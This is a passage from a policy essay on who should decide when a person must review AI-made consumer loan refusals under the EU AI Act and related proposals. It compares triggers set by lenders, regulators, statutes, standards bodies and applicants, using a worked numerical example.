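For the lender, a rule modelled on the Illinois bill might allow only a person to refuse a consumer loan. With enough staff, reviewers would correct about 82 of the 136 wrongful refusals, at a cost of €50,000. But €30,000 of that would go on reviewing the 6,000 clear refusals, where reviewers would correct about four mistakes that would otherwise cost applicants some €18,000 in total. If the only aim is to prevent losses, this rule requires too much review even when applicants' losses count in full.

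### The case for providers and deployers

Only the provider and the lender could have produced the table of doubtful, ordinary and clear refusals. They may know, for example, that the system often misjudges applicants with a foreign credit history. Legislators would have to write the rule without this information. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly warn that a fixed list of measures against automation bias for all uses could miss important features of the setting.

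Companies can also react faster than lawmakers. A lender could increase its reviews the same afternoon it noticed a problem, whereas a parliament might need years to change a statute. Insurance Thought Leadership's article *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* argues that there is no "magic number" for how often people should check AI decisions, and that regulators should not try to set one. It suggests a basic rate of review that rises after events such as a change to the model, a spike in overrides, complaints or unexpected differences between groups of customers. But a company that chooses these events also decides how many complaints it must receive before it increases its reviews.

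The strongest practical objection to broad triggers is that they overwhelm reviewers, as approval prompts overwhelm people who use AI agents. Suppose the lender can afford €20,000 of staff time, enough for 4,000 careful reviews. If it uses those reviews for the doubtful and ordinary refusals, reviewers correct 78 mistakes. If a statute requires the same staff to review all 10,000 refusals and their detection rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent, they correct only 41. Htin adds that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

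These are good reasons to let companies estimate the chance of error, the detection rate and the cost of a review, but not to let them decide how much an applicant's €5,000 should count. Despite its technical knowledge, the provider doesn't know how much time the lender's staff have. It also sells to lenders, who may prefer a product that needs less review.

Contracts won't necessarily correct this. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that until the postponed duties apply, only contracts are likely to settle whether an AI service has real human backup. A contract may protect a lender that buys the software, but an applicant the lender refuses is not a party to it.

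The AI Act does limit the lender's freedom in two ways. First, adding a reviewer won't qualify its system for the Article 6(3) exemption from the high-risk duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption is not available for systems that profile people, and a score based on an applicant's financial behaviour would normally count as profiling. Second, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, lenders must complete an assessment before they use such a system. It must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, and the lender must notify the authorities of the results. The lender would therefore have to record the applicants' losses, but it could still set its threshold at 8.3 per cent.

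### Regulators, standards bodies and applicants

A regulator could set the value judgment and leave the estimates to companies. It might tell lenders to count each wrongful refusal of a consumer loan as a loss of €5,000, and revise the figure every few years. Each lender would then work out its own threshold from its own error rates, detection rates and costs. The figure would be crude, since a refusal harms some applicants far more than others, but it would be public.

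Regulators can be slow as well. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that they were originally due on 2 February. In May the Commission published only a draft, and it took comments until 23 June. In Spain, AESIA expects to keep revising its own guide as the European standards develop.

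A regulator has to know what the reviewer is for before choosing a trigger. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) sets out the roles that people might play so that regulators can choose among them. Htin describes two of them. In a friction role, a person deliberately slows the decision down, for example by recording their own reasons before they see a score. Friction works only if it applies to every decision of that type. In a resilience role, the person is a fail-safe for unusual cases, so the system should call on them only when it is uncertain.

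Delegated acts fall between statutes and regulators' rules. The legislature passes a law that lets the executive fill in or change certain details, usually subject to the legislature's veto. The AI Act lets the Commission extend the list of high-risk uses this way, but not specify which decisions within those uses need a person. The British power to define meaningful human involvement by regulation comes closer to allowing that. Using such powers is faster than passing a new statute, but parliaments can usually only accept or reject the text.

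Standards bodies have technical expertise but a weaker claim to decide about rights. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the members of the European committee responsible for AI standards come largely from industry. Its standards could therefore favour companies that want few reviews. Laux cites an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24368, that calls for a qualified person to authorise the automated decisions of high-risk systems. This requirement is stricter than Article 14, and no parliament voted for it either.

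Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that standards will resolve all the difficult normative questions the Act leaves open. Standards bodies seem better suited to questions of measurement, such as how to plant errors and calculate a detection rate. Laux also wants standards to require organisations to disclose how well their reviewers perform, which would help whoever makes the value judgments.

Applicants could also trigger the review themselves. They know better than anyone how much a refusal harms them, and someone who can easily borrow elsewhere won't bother to ask. Suppose 1,000 of the lender's refused applicants request a review, including one in five of those it wrongly refused. Reviewers would see 27 of the 136 mistakes and correct about 16. New information from applicants might raise the detection rate, but even a perfect reviewer could correct only 27. Review on request therefore works better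 alongside another trigger than in place of one.

Trade unions can negotiate triggers too. Khan sees collective agreements as a template for legislation because unions have won strong review provisions that reflect how people work with these systems. A union of loan officers might secure smaller caseloads and protection for officers who override the system, both of which could raise the detection rate. But the union represents the officers, whose interests will not always match the applicants'.

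### Institutional distrust

Laux's answer is to design institutions on the assumption that everyone in them may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux derives six principles for human overseers, mainly in public bodies. Applied to the lender's trigger, they might work as follows:

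- Justification: the lender explains its threshold and provides evidence that its reviewers catch errors.
- Periodical mandates: the lender regularly changes its outside auditor, so that the auditor does not depend on repeat business.
- Collective decisions: several people set the threshold together.
- Limited competence of institutions: the body that sets the threshold does not also judge the results.
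- Justiciability and accountability: applicants can complain to an authority or go to court.
- Transparency: the lender publishes the threshold and its reviewers' results in a form that ordinary people can understand.

The principles can conflict. Laux acknowledges that changing auditors frequently may prevent any of them from learning the system well. Group decisions can also amplify individual mistakes, and Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to benefit from combining their judgments. If the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is meant to make reviewers more competent, Laux would add a third person.

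A lender could follow all six principles and still keep its threshold at 8.3 per cent. Publishing the figure might embarrass the lender into reviewing more cases, and a court might object. But the principles don't set how much weight the applicant's loss deserves, so somebody with the authority to decide that still has to. Laux accepts that people will agree more easily on benchmarks for safety than for fairness.

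### Dividing the decision

Legislators could make the value judgment in a statute and leave the technical threshold to companies. The statute would name a protected decision, such as the refusal of a consumer loan, and specify the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers must correct. It would also need to limit the share of correct refusals that reviewers overturn, because they could otherwise meet the target by approving everyone. The lender would then choose which cases to send to a person. None of the laws described earlier works this way.

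The table compares the possible triggers for the same lender. The last column gives the detection rate across all wrongful refusals, including those that no reviewer sees.

| Trigger | Refusals reviewed | Mistakes corrected | Share of all 136 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's threshold, based on its own loss | 500 | 36 | 26% |
| Regulator's threshold, based on the applicant's loss | 4,000 | 78 | 57% |
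| Statute covering every refusal, with enough staff | 10,000 | 82 | 60% |
| Statute covering every refusal, with staff for 4,000 careful reviews | 10,000 | 41 | 30% |
| Applicant's request | 1,000 | 16 | 12% |

If the statute required lenders to correct half of all wrongful refusals, this lender would have to correct 68. Its reviewers now catch 60 per cent of the wrongful refusals they see, so it would need to review about 3,200 refusals, at a cost of roughly €15,800. If giving reviewers better information raised that rate to 80 per cent and the cost per review to €8, the lender could meet the target with 1,750 reviews for €14,000. It would save money by helping its reviewers catch more errors, whereas a duty to review every refusal mainly encourages it to make each review cheaper.

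The required rate has to cover mistakes that never reach a reviewer. Otherwise the lender could send its staff a few obvious errors and report an excellent result. Anyone who tests compliance with planted errors should therefore insert them before the trigger is applied. A planted error counts as a miss if the system classes it as a clear refusal and nobody reviews it.

A fixed percentage could also penalise a better system. Suppose an improved version made only 40 wrongful refusals, all too hard for reviewers to spot. Its detection rate would be zero, but it would harm fewer applicants than the present system, which leaves 58 wrongful refusals after reviewers correct 78 of its 136 mistakes. The statute could avoid this by letting lenders meet either the required rate or a limit on the mistakes that remain. According to Griesel and Matschak, the expert group behind the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines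 similarly allowed more intensive testing to make up for less human oversight.

Either target needs a definition of a wrongful refusal. As in the bank's test with planted errors, the standard would probably be the lender's own lending rules. A lender could then report fewer mistakes by tightening those rules, so that more of its refusals counted as correct. To prevent this, the regulator would have to approve the rules used in the test, or at least check whether they had changed since the previous test.
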